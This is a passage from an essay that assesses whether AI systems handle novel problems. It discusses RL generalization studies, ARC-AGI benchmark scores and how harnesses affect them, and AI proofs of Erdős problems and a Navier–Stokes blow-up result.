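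RL has also done badly when a problem needs a different kind of solution. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) tested models on programming tasks that involved simulating moving objects. After RL, models solved 60–70% of tasks with certain unseen combinations of features, up from almost none. They still solved almost none that involved qualitatively new motion, such as perfectly repeating paths. Results were worse on the mathematics problems in *OMEGA* (2025), where models had limited success at combining skills and near-zero accuracy in most settings that required a new strategy. These strategies were already known to science, so they fall short of the fourth degree of novelty.

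### From small models to frontier systems

Many of the controlled experiments used models far smaller than commercial ones, but the ability to handle longer combinations seems to hold in larger models. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing mathematics problems so that each answer was needed to solve the next problem. On chains of three problems, a model with 4 billion parameters reached 69.4% accuracy after practicing on pairs, compared with 40.3% after ordinary RL. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%. This doesn't settle whether the models gained a new ability, since becoming more reliable at what they could already do would also raise accuracy.

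| Study | Largest model | Did RL add abilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | 32 billion parameters | No, and it often removed some |
| Yang | 32 billion | Rarely |
| *Composition-RL* | 30 billion | Better at longer chains, for either reason |
| Abdulsalam and colleagues | 4 billion | Yes, through new shortcuts |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.1 billion | Yes, on problems just beyond earlier training |

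The larger models in the table gave weaker evidence of new abilities, but size is probably not the reason. Yue et al. and Yang used ordinary mathematics and physics, which pretraining covers well. The two most favorable studies used tasks that left room for improvement.

None of these studies tested a leading commercial system, and outsiders generally can't get the base model they would need for a comparison. Commercial RL may also use far more computing power and let models use tools over many steps. Yue and colleagues left open whether larger-scale RL would eventually surpass the base model. A stronger base model should succeed at least occasionally on more problems, which would give RL more successes to reinforce. But under GRPO, the model would still learn nothing from a problem if every attempt failed.

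For some forecasts, whether RL teaches a model new methods or only makes it more reliable matters less than it seems. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts is almost useless if nobody can tell which attempt is right, but one that succeeds half the time may be very useful, even if RL taught it no new method. Where a computer can check the answers, a user could run the less reliable model many times instead. Greater reliability is therefore most valuable where checking is difficult, but this kind of RL is also hardest to apply there.

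### Manufactured coverage

Developers can also create examples where few existed by building practice environments, which give a model tasks and score its work. The environments in *ReSyn* (2026) pair each question with a program that scores a correct answer 1 and a wrong answer 0. The same method works for office software if a program can check whether the model completed the task.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel describes a supply chain of companies that build environments to teach AI models to use web browsers or create financial models in Excel. He quotes AI researcher Beren Millidge, who says developers have paid experts, including people with doctorates and medical degrees, billions of dollars to write questions and demonstrate their reasoning. Millidge compares this to the expert systems of earlier decades, whose builders paid specialists to turn their knowledge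 into explicit rules.

Such training can close a gap without making the model better at generalizing, because the developer has moved particular tasks into the training distribution. A forecaster who saw only the rising scores could wrongly conclude that the AGI-lite stage was ending.

Patel thinks the spending is evidence that models lack an ability. He argues that if models will soon learn on the job, there is little point in teaching them all these skills in advance, and if they won't, AGI is not imminent. People don't need to rehearse every program they might use. Millidge drew a similar conclusion and lengthened his AI timelines slightly, because he thought needing so many expert examples showed that models lacked the central learning ability of an AGI.

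Patel illustrates the point with a conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. Part of the biologist's work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher said it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel agrees, but thinks the researcher overlooked what makes human workers valuable. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and a job contains many such small tasks, so building a training program for every one would not be worthwhile.

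One reply is that teaching a skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers but thinks most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one company. Developers also have customers who will pay for spreadsheet skills now, so they might buy this training even if they expected a general learner within a few years. Patel counters that a company about to automate AI research wouldn't need to teach its models to make slides. Spending on this training is some evidence for his view, but commercial motives make it weaker evidence than he suggests.

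A more ambitious reply is that training in enough varied environments may produce general ability. A reader of Patel's essay suggested that such training could do for acting in the world what pretraining did for common sense, resulting in a system that can enter a new situation and work out what to do, taking notes as it goes. Like Nesov, the reader imagined AI systems building their own training for skills they lacked. The systems might need 1,000 times as much data as a person but still learn faster, because tens of thousands of copies could gather it. The reader conceded that this would not work for a skill like winning a war, since nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars.

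Researchers could test this by training a model in many domains while leaving out one domain and its close relatives. If broad training produces general ability, the model should do much better in the missing domain than a model trained in only a few domains. Researchers could also measure how much training each new domain takes. If models are becoming better learners, the hundredth domain should take far fewer examples than the tenth did. If each new domain of similar difficulty takes about as much training as the last, developers are only adding to the list of domains the model covers.

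The evidence on transfer is modest. Yang's comparison included 16 models trained under length limits that let their starting models finish nearly all their answers. All 16 became more reliable at physics after RL, by an average of about three percentage points, although physics made up at most about 1% of the RL data where developers reported the mix. Training on mathematics therefore seems to have improved performance in physics, but it rarely enabled the models to solve physics problems they could not solve before. Pretraining had also covered physics, so this did not test transfer to an unfamiliar domain.

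Zhang and colleagues controlled the pretraining data too. They presented the same kinds of arithmetic problem in a different setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. When that setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, RL did not enable the model to transfer its skills there. At 1%, it did, even on the hardest problems. This suggests that a small amount of coverage can be enough, but the model was tiny, and we can't tell from this result how much a much larger model would need.

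A commercial developer could use its own records to check whether its models need less training to learn new domains than they used to. Outsiders have to invent unfamiliar tasks instead, and the developer may still have trained on something similar, just as it can train on puzzles that resemble ARC.

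## Results on puzzles designed to be unfamiliar

The best-known tasks of this kind are the three ARC-AGI tests. François Chollet published the first in 2019, and ARC Prize, which he co-founded, released the second in March 2025 and the third in March 2026. Each puzzle has its own rule, so test-takers shouldn't be able to prepare for it. The rules require only what small children already know, such as how to count and what an object is. A system that is strong in knowledge but weak at novel problems should therefore do badly. The tests are designed for the third degree on the four-degree scale of novelty, where the test-taker has to learn unfamiliar rules on the spot.

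### Grids with a hidden rule

The first two versions use colored grids. As Chollet and colleagues explain, each puzzle comes with at least two worked examples, and typically three. Each example pairs an input grid with the output grid that the hidden rule produces from it. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colors. The test-taker has to infer the rule and gets two attempts to build the output for a new input.

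In the first example of a simple invented puzzle, the input has a small red shape, a small blue shape and, at the right edge, a large green shape. The output has only the green one. The rule could be to keep the green shape, the largest shape or the shape furthest to the right. In the second example, the output keeps a red shape, which is the largest and is on the left. Of these rules, only "keep the largest" fits both examples. Real ARC puzzles usually have more complicated rules, but solving them also involves thinking of possible rules and checking them against the examples.

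Two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and together they solved all of them. Morris and colleagues used a much lower human average, 64.2%, so the baseline depends heavily on who takes the test and which puzzles they get. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and the organizers kept only the puzzles that at least two of them solved. When ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of a test, it means that each puzzle can be solved by some ordinary people, not that a typical person would solve them all.

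Progress on the first version was slow for years. The winning program of 2020 solved 20% of the private puzzles. By early 2024, developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold, but the best score was only about 34%, according to *ARC-AGI-2*, the paper that introduced the second version. This is good evidence that scaling up pretraining was not enough to close the gap.

Two other methods did much better. One was test-time training, in which a model trains on each puzzle's examples during the test. The winning team in the 2024 competition used it to score 53.5%. The other was step-by-step reasoning, which took OpenAI's o3-preview to 75% in December 2024, and to 88% when it reasoned for longer. Estimates of what the higher score cost range from over $1,000 per puzzle, in a forum comment titled *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), to over $20,000, in Chollet's textbook.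 The comment also reports that Gemini 3 Pro matched the 75% in November 2025 for about 49 cents per puzzle, compared with $200 for o3-preview.

The second version kept the format but had more complex rules, and scores fell almost to zero. At the test's launch, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 1.3% of the puzzles and Claude 3.7 solved none, eWeek reported. In May 2025, o3 scored 3.0%. By December, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize (2025). A refinement loop built by the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, but raised the cost from $0.81 to about $31 per puzzle. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 90% on both grid tests, according to Alberto's newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

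### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles with 135 simple turn-based games. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. In a game called cd82, the player has to reproduce a target picture. One control rotates a container and another pours paint. The player has to work out that the container's position determines which side gets the paint, then line it up before pouring.

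The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each completed level, it is

(human actions / AI actions)²,

with a maximum of 1. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more because they require a better understanding of the game. The formula makes it hard to score well by trying everything. It also means that a score of 60% is not the same as completing 60% of the games, since a system could complete more of them inefficiently.

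An AI's score depends heavily on the choice of human baseline. At the launch, The Decoder described the baseline as the second-best result among ten first-time players. In September, ARC Prize compared Astra with the median number of actions among players who completed each level. Suppose the second-best player takes 20 actions, the median player 30 and an AI 40. The AI scores 25% against the first baseline and 56% against the second. Scores based on different baselines may therefore not be comparable.

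ARC Prize's launch announcement (2026) stated that humans score 100% and frontier AI 0.26%. People again got 100% because some of them could complete every game, while the AI's figure also reflected its efficiency. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) used gameplay logs to estimate that the average human tester would score 48% under the efficiency formula. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but an average well below 100% is to be expected because the formula compares everyone with good or typical players and gives no credit for unfinished levels.

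At first, the best published AI score was 0.37%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The table shows how the leading scores rose from there, excluding results that used special harnesses.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.5 | By May | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | By July | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% |
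| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |

### Two scores for one model

Astra has a second official score, 99.9%, because ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. ARC Prize's testing policy describes the Standard harness as a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models. With this harness, a model can keep notes throughout a game, but it has to decide what to write down. The Provider Adapter harness adds features that the model's developer built for long conversations. Astra's features preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and summarize the earlier parts of a long game.

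ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings for how much it should reason before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The adapter runs were also cheaper at every setting. The article warns against the widely circulated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the two models used different harnesses. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, still a very large improvement in less than three months.

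OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. OpenAI found that the harness discarded Sol's hidden reasoning after every action, so the model had access to its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of dropping it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. With these changes, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official harness.

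A person under the same conditions would forget their thoughts after every move and have to start again from a few notes. They might do badly at chess too, but that wouldn't show that they couldn't handle novelty. The harness therefore affects which weakness the test measures. With the Standard harness, the test measures both whether a model can learn unfamiliar rules and whether it can choose the right things to write down. ARC Prize thinks an AGI should be able to do both, and it needs a common interface to compare companies fairly.

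The adapter results are more informative about AGI-lite. The adapter supplies memory but no ideas about particular games. Claude Opus 4.6 had a hand-written harness that did supply such ideas, and it scored 97.1% on a game the harness had been set up for. If novelty had been the main obstacle, better memory should not have helped so much. But outsiders can't read the hidden reasoning that the adapter preserves, so it is harder to find out how Astra solved the games.

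The bottom row of the table is strange because, under the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort. This may be because at low effort it did some of its thinking in hidden reasoning, which was then lost, while with no effort it wrote more of what it needed in its notes. ARC Prize doesn't explain the result, and checking this explanation would require analyzing the notes.

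Other developers have reported even larger harness effects. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, says that Claude Opus 5 completed every level and scored 99.95% with its harness, compared with the official 30.16%. This is a vendor's claim about its own product. Results on the public games would also be weaker evidence than those on the hidden games, because developers can adjust a harness until it works on games they can play. ARC Prize (2026) reports that a winning entrant in the first stage of the 2026 competition said scores on the public games did not reliably predict those on the official leaderboard.

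### Three patterns of error

On May 1, 2026, ARC Prize published a study of how models fail at the games. It examined 160 replays by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, along with the reasoning the models wrote as they played. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the three patterns the study found.

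The most common failure was to notice what individual actions did without understanding how the game worked. In the game cd82, Opus had learned by its fourth step that one control rotated the container, and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never concluded from these facts that it should line up the container before pouring.

The models also misidentified new games as old ones such as Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. GPT-5.5 classified a game about combinations of keys as possibly Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. It then wasted its actions applying Breakout's rules. This looks a lot like the reliance on templates that Thane Ruthenis described.

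Finally, the models often learned nothing from completing a level, or learned something false. In a game called ka59, the player has to match shapes and push them. Opus wrongly inferred that clicking would teleport its character, but it completed the first level in 37 actions because the layout was simple enough for this theory to work. It treated this success as confirmation, kept clicking in the second level and never recovered.

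The two models failed in different ways. Opus tended to settle on a theory early and keep it whatever happened. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities but had trouble choosing one. In one game, it correctly identified a mirror effect, but instead of acting on it, it then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

OpenAI's later experiment casts some doubt on what these errors show. A model that loses its reasoning after each action may fail to connect what it learned at step four with what it learned at step six because it no longer has its earlier reasoning. It may also keep inventing new theories because it has to interpret the game again every turn. But poor memory doesn't explain why a model would guess Breakout in the first place. Nor does it easily explain why Opus kept its teleportation theory from one level to the next.

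In July, OpenAI found that Sol still spent a long time on each action and made little progress under the official harness, as ARC Prize had seen with GPT-5.5. When Sol had access to its earlier reasoning, it learned more from previous moves and followed more coherent strategies. This suggests that the harness caused a good part of the problem, at least in that model.

Astra, by contrast, wrote the notes that Marcus called symbolic world models in a shorthand it had made up. One note read "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which gives the turn, the player's position, what the player is carrying and which way it faces. Other notes listed the order in which several mechanisms had to change length. To write plans like these, Astra combined separate observations into a working account of the game, which Opus 4.7 failed to do in cd82.

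In a separate setup that let it run code, Astra also tested its theories. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for predicting the patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened. Such a check would have helped Opus 4.7 in ka59, where a prediction about teleporting would soon have failed. But the human testers could not run code, so this result reflects the model and its tools together.

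ARC Prize has not published an error count for Astra that can be compared with the May study. Astra's replays under the Standard harness would be the ones to check, because it lost more than a third of the available points there. Some of those losses may come from the mistakes seen in the May study, and others from poor notes or wasted moves.

### Better reasoning or more practice

The rise in scores could mean that models became better at unfamiliar problems in general, or that they trained on similar puzzles. The smaller improvement from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro has the same two possible explanations.

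The best evidence that models have practiced on ARC puzzles comes from a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize gives models the colored grids as rows of digits, and its instructions mention neither ARC nor colors. Yet while solving a puzzle, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, their colors in ARC. Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC material was well represented in the model's training data. They suspect that this helped models solve the first two ARC tests, but can't tell how much it helped or whether the developers intended it.

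Gemini could have learned the color code from the public puzzles, which are on the web, or from any discussion of them, without having seen the test puzzles. But the public and test puzzles may be similar enough that practice on one set helps with the other. A model that has seen thousands of rules about moving, copying and counting shapes may only have to combine them in a new way. An ARC puzzle would then be a second-degree problem for the model, though it might still be third-degree for a person seeing one for the first time.

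The test puzzles may also have leaked. To test commercial models, ARC Prize sends puzzles to companies' servers, which Chollet and colleagues acknowledge carries some risk. It keeps another set fully private for its competition, which limits entrants' computing power. The 2025 winner, a team called NVARC, relied heavily on artificially generated data and scored 24% on this set. Leaks could explain the gap between 24% and the commercial models' later scores, but much larger models and budgets explain it at least as well.

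Some very small systems make the grid scores harder to interpret. CompressARC, an entry in the 2025 competition, is a network with 76,000 adjustable numbers, compared with billions in a typical language model. It begins each puzzle with random values and trains only on that puzzle, looking for the most compact description of it, so it has no practice on other puzzles to draw on. It solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1's evaluation puzzles and about 4% of ARC-AGI-2's.

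Case and Danger used no neural network in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Their program has some built-in knowledge of shapes and patterns, and it searches for short rules that account for the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of computing time on each. When they combined it with NVARC's 2025 system, it scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard.

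These results count against the strictest version of the coverage thesis, since a system can discover some new rules with almost no prior examples. They also show that solving some of the puzzles doesn't require general intelligence, because neither program can do much else. But both programs scored far below Sol's 90%, so they don't explain the leading scores.

Comparing the grid tests with the games is more useful. In July, Sol solved over 90% of the grid puzzles but scored only 7.8% on the games, which is roughly what we would expect if it had practiced on grids. But the games also require exploration and memory, and Sol did much better when OpenAI fixed the memory problem, so part of the gap came from the harness. Part of it was real, because Sol's 38.3% on the public games was still below the estimated human average of 48%.

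Models scored close to zero at the launch of both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, but this is weak evidence that AI isn't getting better at novel problems in general. ARC Prize designs its tests to be easy for people and hard for current AI, so a low starting score is almost guaranteed even if AI is improving. A drop in scores would be stronger evidence on a new test whose designers had not considered what AI could do.

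This choice has less effect on how long models took to catch up. o3-preview scored 88% on ARC-AGI-1 about five years after the test was published. A model passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2 within 16 months, and Astra took just over five months to reach 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness. If each new format required a fixed amount of specialized work, these intervals should not have shrunk so much. But developers may have worked harder on the later tests. ARC had become a standard way to advertise a model by then, and a company can make practice games faster than ARC Prize can invent new ones.

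OpenAI also cites Slay the Spire 2, a card game that was not designed to defeat AI and was released after Sol's training data ended. Mollick showed Sol winning one of the game's randomized daily challenges. Sol could have read many guides to the original game, though none to the sequel, so the result is a better example of adapting known strategies than of learning unfamiliar rules.

Astra's efficiency is probably the best evidence of a general improvement. With the adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works, though it had expected efficiency to remain a clear difference between people and AI even after AI could complete the games. A model that relied on trial and error could not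 be this efficient on hidden games.

Counting actions favors the model in one respect, because thinking between moves doesn't add to the count. People often press buttons to see what happens, while a model can consider many possibilities before it acts. The count also leaves out all of Astra's training, which Chollet's definition of intelligence would include as experience.

Astra was expensive too. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before small bonuses for finishing. The same money would have paid for nearly 1,500 human attempts. The high cost matters for measuring efficient learning but much less for a forecast, since the cost of matching o3-preview's 75% on the first test fell about 400-fold in a year.

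Both explanations are probably partly right. The color codes are solid evidence that ARC material reached at least one model's training data, and they justify giving less weight to the scores on the first two tests. The evidence of practice is weaker for ARC-AGI-3, where the test games were hidden and efficiency affected the score. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar games Astra trained on, so its score doesn't prove that it would do as well on the next unfamiliar format.

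### What the puzzles leave out

Some researchers doubt that ARC measures general ability at all. In Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, computer scientist Ben Recht objected that ARC is "so specific and weird". José Hernández-Orallo, another computer scientist, thought it might only test how well a model recognizes images. He was less impressed by o3's results because earlier language models could solve similar problems accurately when the grids were described in words. Both were discussing the original grid test in early 2025.

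The article also raises the possibility of brute force, in which a system generates every possible answer and picks the one that fits best. A system could not literally do this, because even a five-by-five grid has 10²⁵ possible colorings, and most ARC grids are larger. It can instead generate many possible rules and discard those that don't fit the examples, as Case and Danger's program does. People who solve the puzzles also try and discard rules. Whether this method counts as brute force or reasoning depends on how well the system chooses which rules to try.

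The games answer some of these objections because they require exploration and their scoring penalizes trying everything. Recht's objection still applies, because playing a colored game with a few controls is very different from running a laboratory or a company. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. It described Astra's result as meaningful progress towards generalization but did not claim that the model was AGI.

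Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, published in October, reports the harsher criticism that Astra's record scores depend on heavily optimized prompts. This does not match ARC Prize's description of the adapter, which preserves reasoning and summarizes old material. The article's claim that rival developers can't use OpenAI's adapter is better supported, and this restriction makes the 99.9% score a poor basis for ranking models.

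These limits affect how much we can learn about AGI-lite from the scores. High scores on ARC-AGI-3 are evidence against a lasting weakness at the third degree of novelty, at least for short games with clear goals. They provide little evidence about the fourth degree, because each game's designer already knew a solution, and players don't have to invent a new concept to find it.

ARC Prize is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself. Case and Danger already refer to a future ARC-AGI-4 as a test of open-ended innovation. Such a test would be much harder to score than a game, because its designers could not list the correct answers in advance. Unsolved research problems also lack an answer list, but in mathematics a new proof can still be checked.

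## Results on unsolved research problems

An unsolved problem has no published answer for a model to memorize. In mathematics, a person or an AI can write a new proof in Lean, a programming language that accepts a proof only if every step follows. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

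Some problems thought to be unsolved already have published solutions. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Slashdot reports that GPT-5 had only found solutions that were already in the literature, and that Weil deleted the claim. In January 2026, OpenAI and the company Harmonic announced a solution to an Erdős problem. According to TechSpot, some mathematicians thought the solution resembled earlier human work.

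Even a problem that really is unsolved may need only published methods. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, warn that a famous problem can sometimes be solved by making a small change, which everyone had missed, to an existing method. Many of the Erdős problems that AI has solved were obscure, and their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. Those solutions belong at the first degree of novelty, or low in the second. If a problem was open, the AI can't have copied the answer, but someone has to read the solution to find out how much of it is new.

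### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

Companies announce the problems their models solve but seldom the ones they fail to solve, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate. The mathematician Terence Tao complained about this in a 2026 lecture and added that companies often don't disclose their costs or how much mathematicians guided the model.

FrontierMath Erdős, a test from the research organization Epoch AI, addresses these complaints. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open in August 2026. He picked the ones that seemed most difficult and interesting, and included only those for which a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. It had no internet access but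 could search 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and its total rose to five. Three of the five concern graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some pairs.

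| Problem | Question | Astra's answer | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If all the subsets of *n* whole numbers have different sums, must the largest number be at least a fixed fraction of 2ⁿ? | No | 2 of 4 |
| 74 | Can a graph need infinitely many colors if every finite part is nearly two-colorable, however strict "nearly" is? | No | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | Do the sums of pairs from *n* whole numbers always involve many more than log *n* different primes? | Yes | 4 of 4 |
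| 548 | Does a graph with enough edges contain every tree of a given size? | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | For every fraction α from 1 up to 2, is there a two-colorable graph that others can avoid only by having at most about *n*^α edges? | Yes | 1 of 3 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time it tried, but failed in all 172 of its attempts at 56 of the other conjectures, with two to five attempts at each. Its successes would be spread more evenly if they were mostly luck. Bloom had chosen all 68 conjectures because they seemed difficult, so an expert's judgment of difficulty poorly predicted which ones Astra could solve.

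The proof of problem 548 is short enough to outline. A tree is a connected graph with no loops, and the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962 says that a graph with *n* points and more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 edges contains every tree with *k* points. Astra's proof puts the points of the graph in every possible order and counts, for each order, how many points share an edge with the first one. If the graph has *m* edges, the total is 2*m*(*n* − 1)!, where the exclamation mark means the product of all the whole numbers up to that one. A second argument shows that if some tree with *k* points is missing, the total is at most (*k* − 2)*n*!. Therefore

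2*m*(*n* − 1)! ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*!, which simplifies to *m* ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*/2.

A graph with more edges than this must contain the tree.

Counting the same thing in two ways is a standard technique, but the choice of what to count seems to be new, and mathematicians had missed it for over 60 years. This is a second-degree solution to a famous problem. Astra's three proofs for problem 126 also use elementary methods. Bloom considers the proof of problem 571 the hardest of the five and says it will take time to understand how it relates to the substantial earlier work on that problem.

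The scores probably understate Astra's mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and then run out of money translating it into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the extreme example of an 18-page proof whose Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. The proof relied on a deep theorem missing from Lean's library.

A project called First Proof avoids this by having experts grade ordinary written proofs. Its problems come from mathematicians who have solved them but not published the solutions, so the problems are known to be solvable. After the first round, one mathematician told Scientific American that the correct AI solutions he had seen felt like 19th-century mathematics, while he and his colleagues were trying to build 21st-century mathematics. In the second round, seven of the ten problems had a passing solution from at least one of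 four AI systems.

### Known and new ideas in one proof

In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture with an 18-page proof. Bloom calls AI's solutions to this and two other famous Erdős problems a watershed. The unit distance proof is the easiest to examine for new ideas, because nine mathematicians, including Bloom, rewrote it and traced where its parts came from. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model produced the mathematics in one shot, and that people then used another AI tool to improve the presentation.

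Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than *n* pairs. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better: for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs is always below *n*^(1+ε) once *n* is large enough. The model found arrangements with at least *n*^(1+ε) pairs for a fixed ε and arbitrarily large *n*. In the mathematicians' version, ε is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed value above zero disproves the conjecture.

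In simplified form, the proof has six steps.

1. Treat the points as complex numbers. Two points are then one unit apart if their difference has size 1. In a grid with spacing 1/5, for example, the step (3 + 4*i*)/5 has size 1 because 3² + 4² = 5². This is a way of describing Erdős's own grid, so it was known.
2. Replace the grid's numbers with a richer system, called a number field, which includes the solutions of more equations. Mathematicians had already thought of using number fields to look for counterexamples.
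3. Use an endless sequence of ever larger fields instead of one fixed field. Alon and colleagues call this a novel ingredient. In a fixed field, the number of steps of size 1 grows too slowly, but along the right sequence it grows exponentially with the size of the field.
4. Find a sequence in which a certain measure of complexity stays bounded as the fields grow. Golod and Shafarevich had shown how to do this, and others had used such sequences to design codes and pack spheres.
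5. Show that each field has enough numbers of size 1. The proof sorts products of primes into classes. There are far more products than classes, so many products share a class, and comparing two from the same class gives a number of size 1. Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a similar argument, but they needed only one number where this proof needs many.
6. Arrange the field's numbers as a regular lattice in a space of many dimensions, keep those within a bounded region and project them onto a plane. The steps from the fifth stage have size 1 in every coordinate, so the projected points are still one unit apart.

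Alon and colleagues say the main novelty is in the two lemmas behind the last two steps. They also conclude that the proof relies crucially on ideas from earlier work, "at least in retrospect". That qualification matters because most experts probably believed the conjecture and so had little reason to assemble these ideas into a counterexample. The model's reasoning included the idea that the enormous complexity of some arrangements might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". Alon had made a related observation about the links between such problems and number theory.

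The proof belongs high in the second degree of novelty. Its third step is the best candidate for a higher degree, but other mathematicians had already used infinite sequences of fields to build combinatorial objects, so the model seems to have applied that idea to a new problem rather than invented it. The proof was also more complicated than necessary. After reading it, Will Sawin, one of the nine, found that a single prime was enough where the model had used many.

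### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed under these equations. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that it can. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest, a smooth outside force acts on it, and a vortex forms that shrinks and stretches as it speeds up.

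The official Navier–Stokes problem allows an outside force, so the result would resolve it. But *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that most people who discuss the problem mean the version without a force, which the proof doesn't address. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

About 10,000 copies of an unreleased model, more capable than Astra, worked together on the proof. They found it 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents, and Astra needed another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. People directed the work by assigning different versions of the question to different groups of agents, moving agents from other problems once a related one had been solved, and using an AI tool to pass the most useful results between groups. No human supplied the proof, but the result doesn't show that an AI would have chosen this problem or organized the work this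 way.

Much of the strategy came from the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that they build an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved solution, and combine them into a solution that reaches infinite speed. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the combined force could be irregular, which the prize rules don't allow. The missing step was to make the combined force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, calls Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

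Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had taken this step for some related equations, with help from several AI models. They published their work the night before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI had started its project after hearing rumors about their work, but says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw it before publication. However, Buckmaster and Alpöge had used OpenAI's products, and the company can't rule out that anonymized data from this use helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely. An unsolved problem is therefore a weaker test if people have discussed partial solutions with the developer's chatbot.

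Work on a simpler equation, for fluid moving through a porous material, gives some idea of what the missing step required. *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (2026) reports that its authors used Claude to reproduce the earlier argument and keep track of its many constants. They came up with the ideas for making the force smooth themselves, and Claude's first version of the proof was overly complicated. The agents in OpenAI's project had to find such ideas on their own, but if the missing step resembles the one for the simpler equation, it extends an existing method, and the Navier–Stokes proof would be another second-degree result, though a very difficult one.

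### What Lean has and hasn't confirmed

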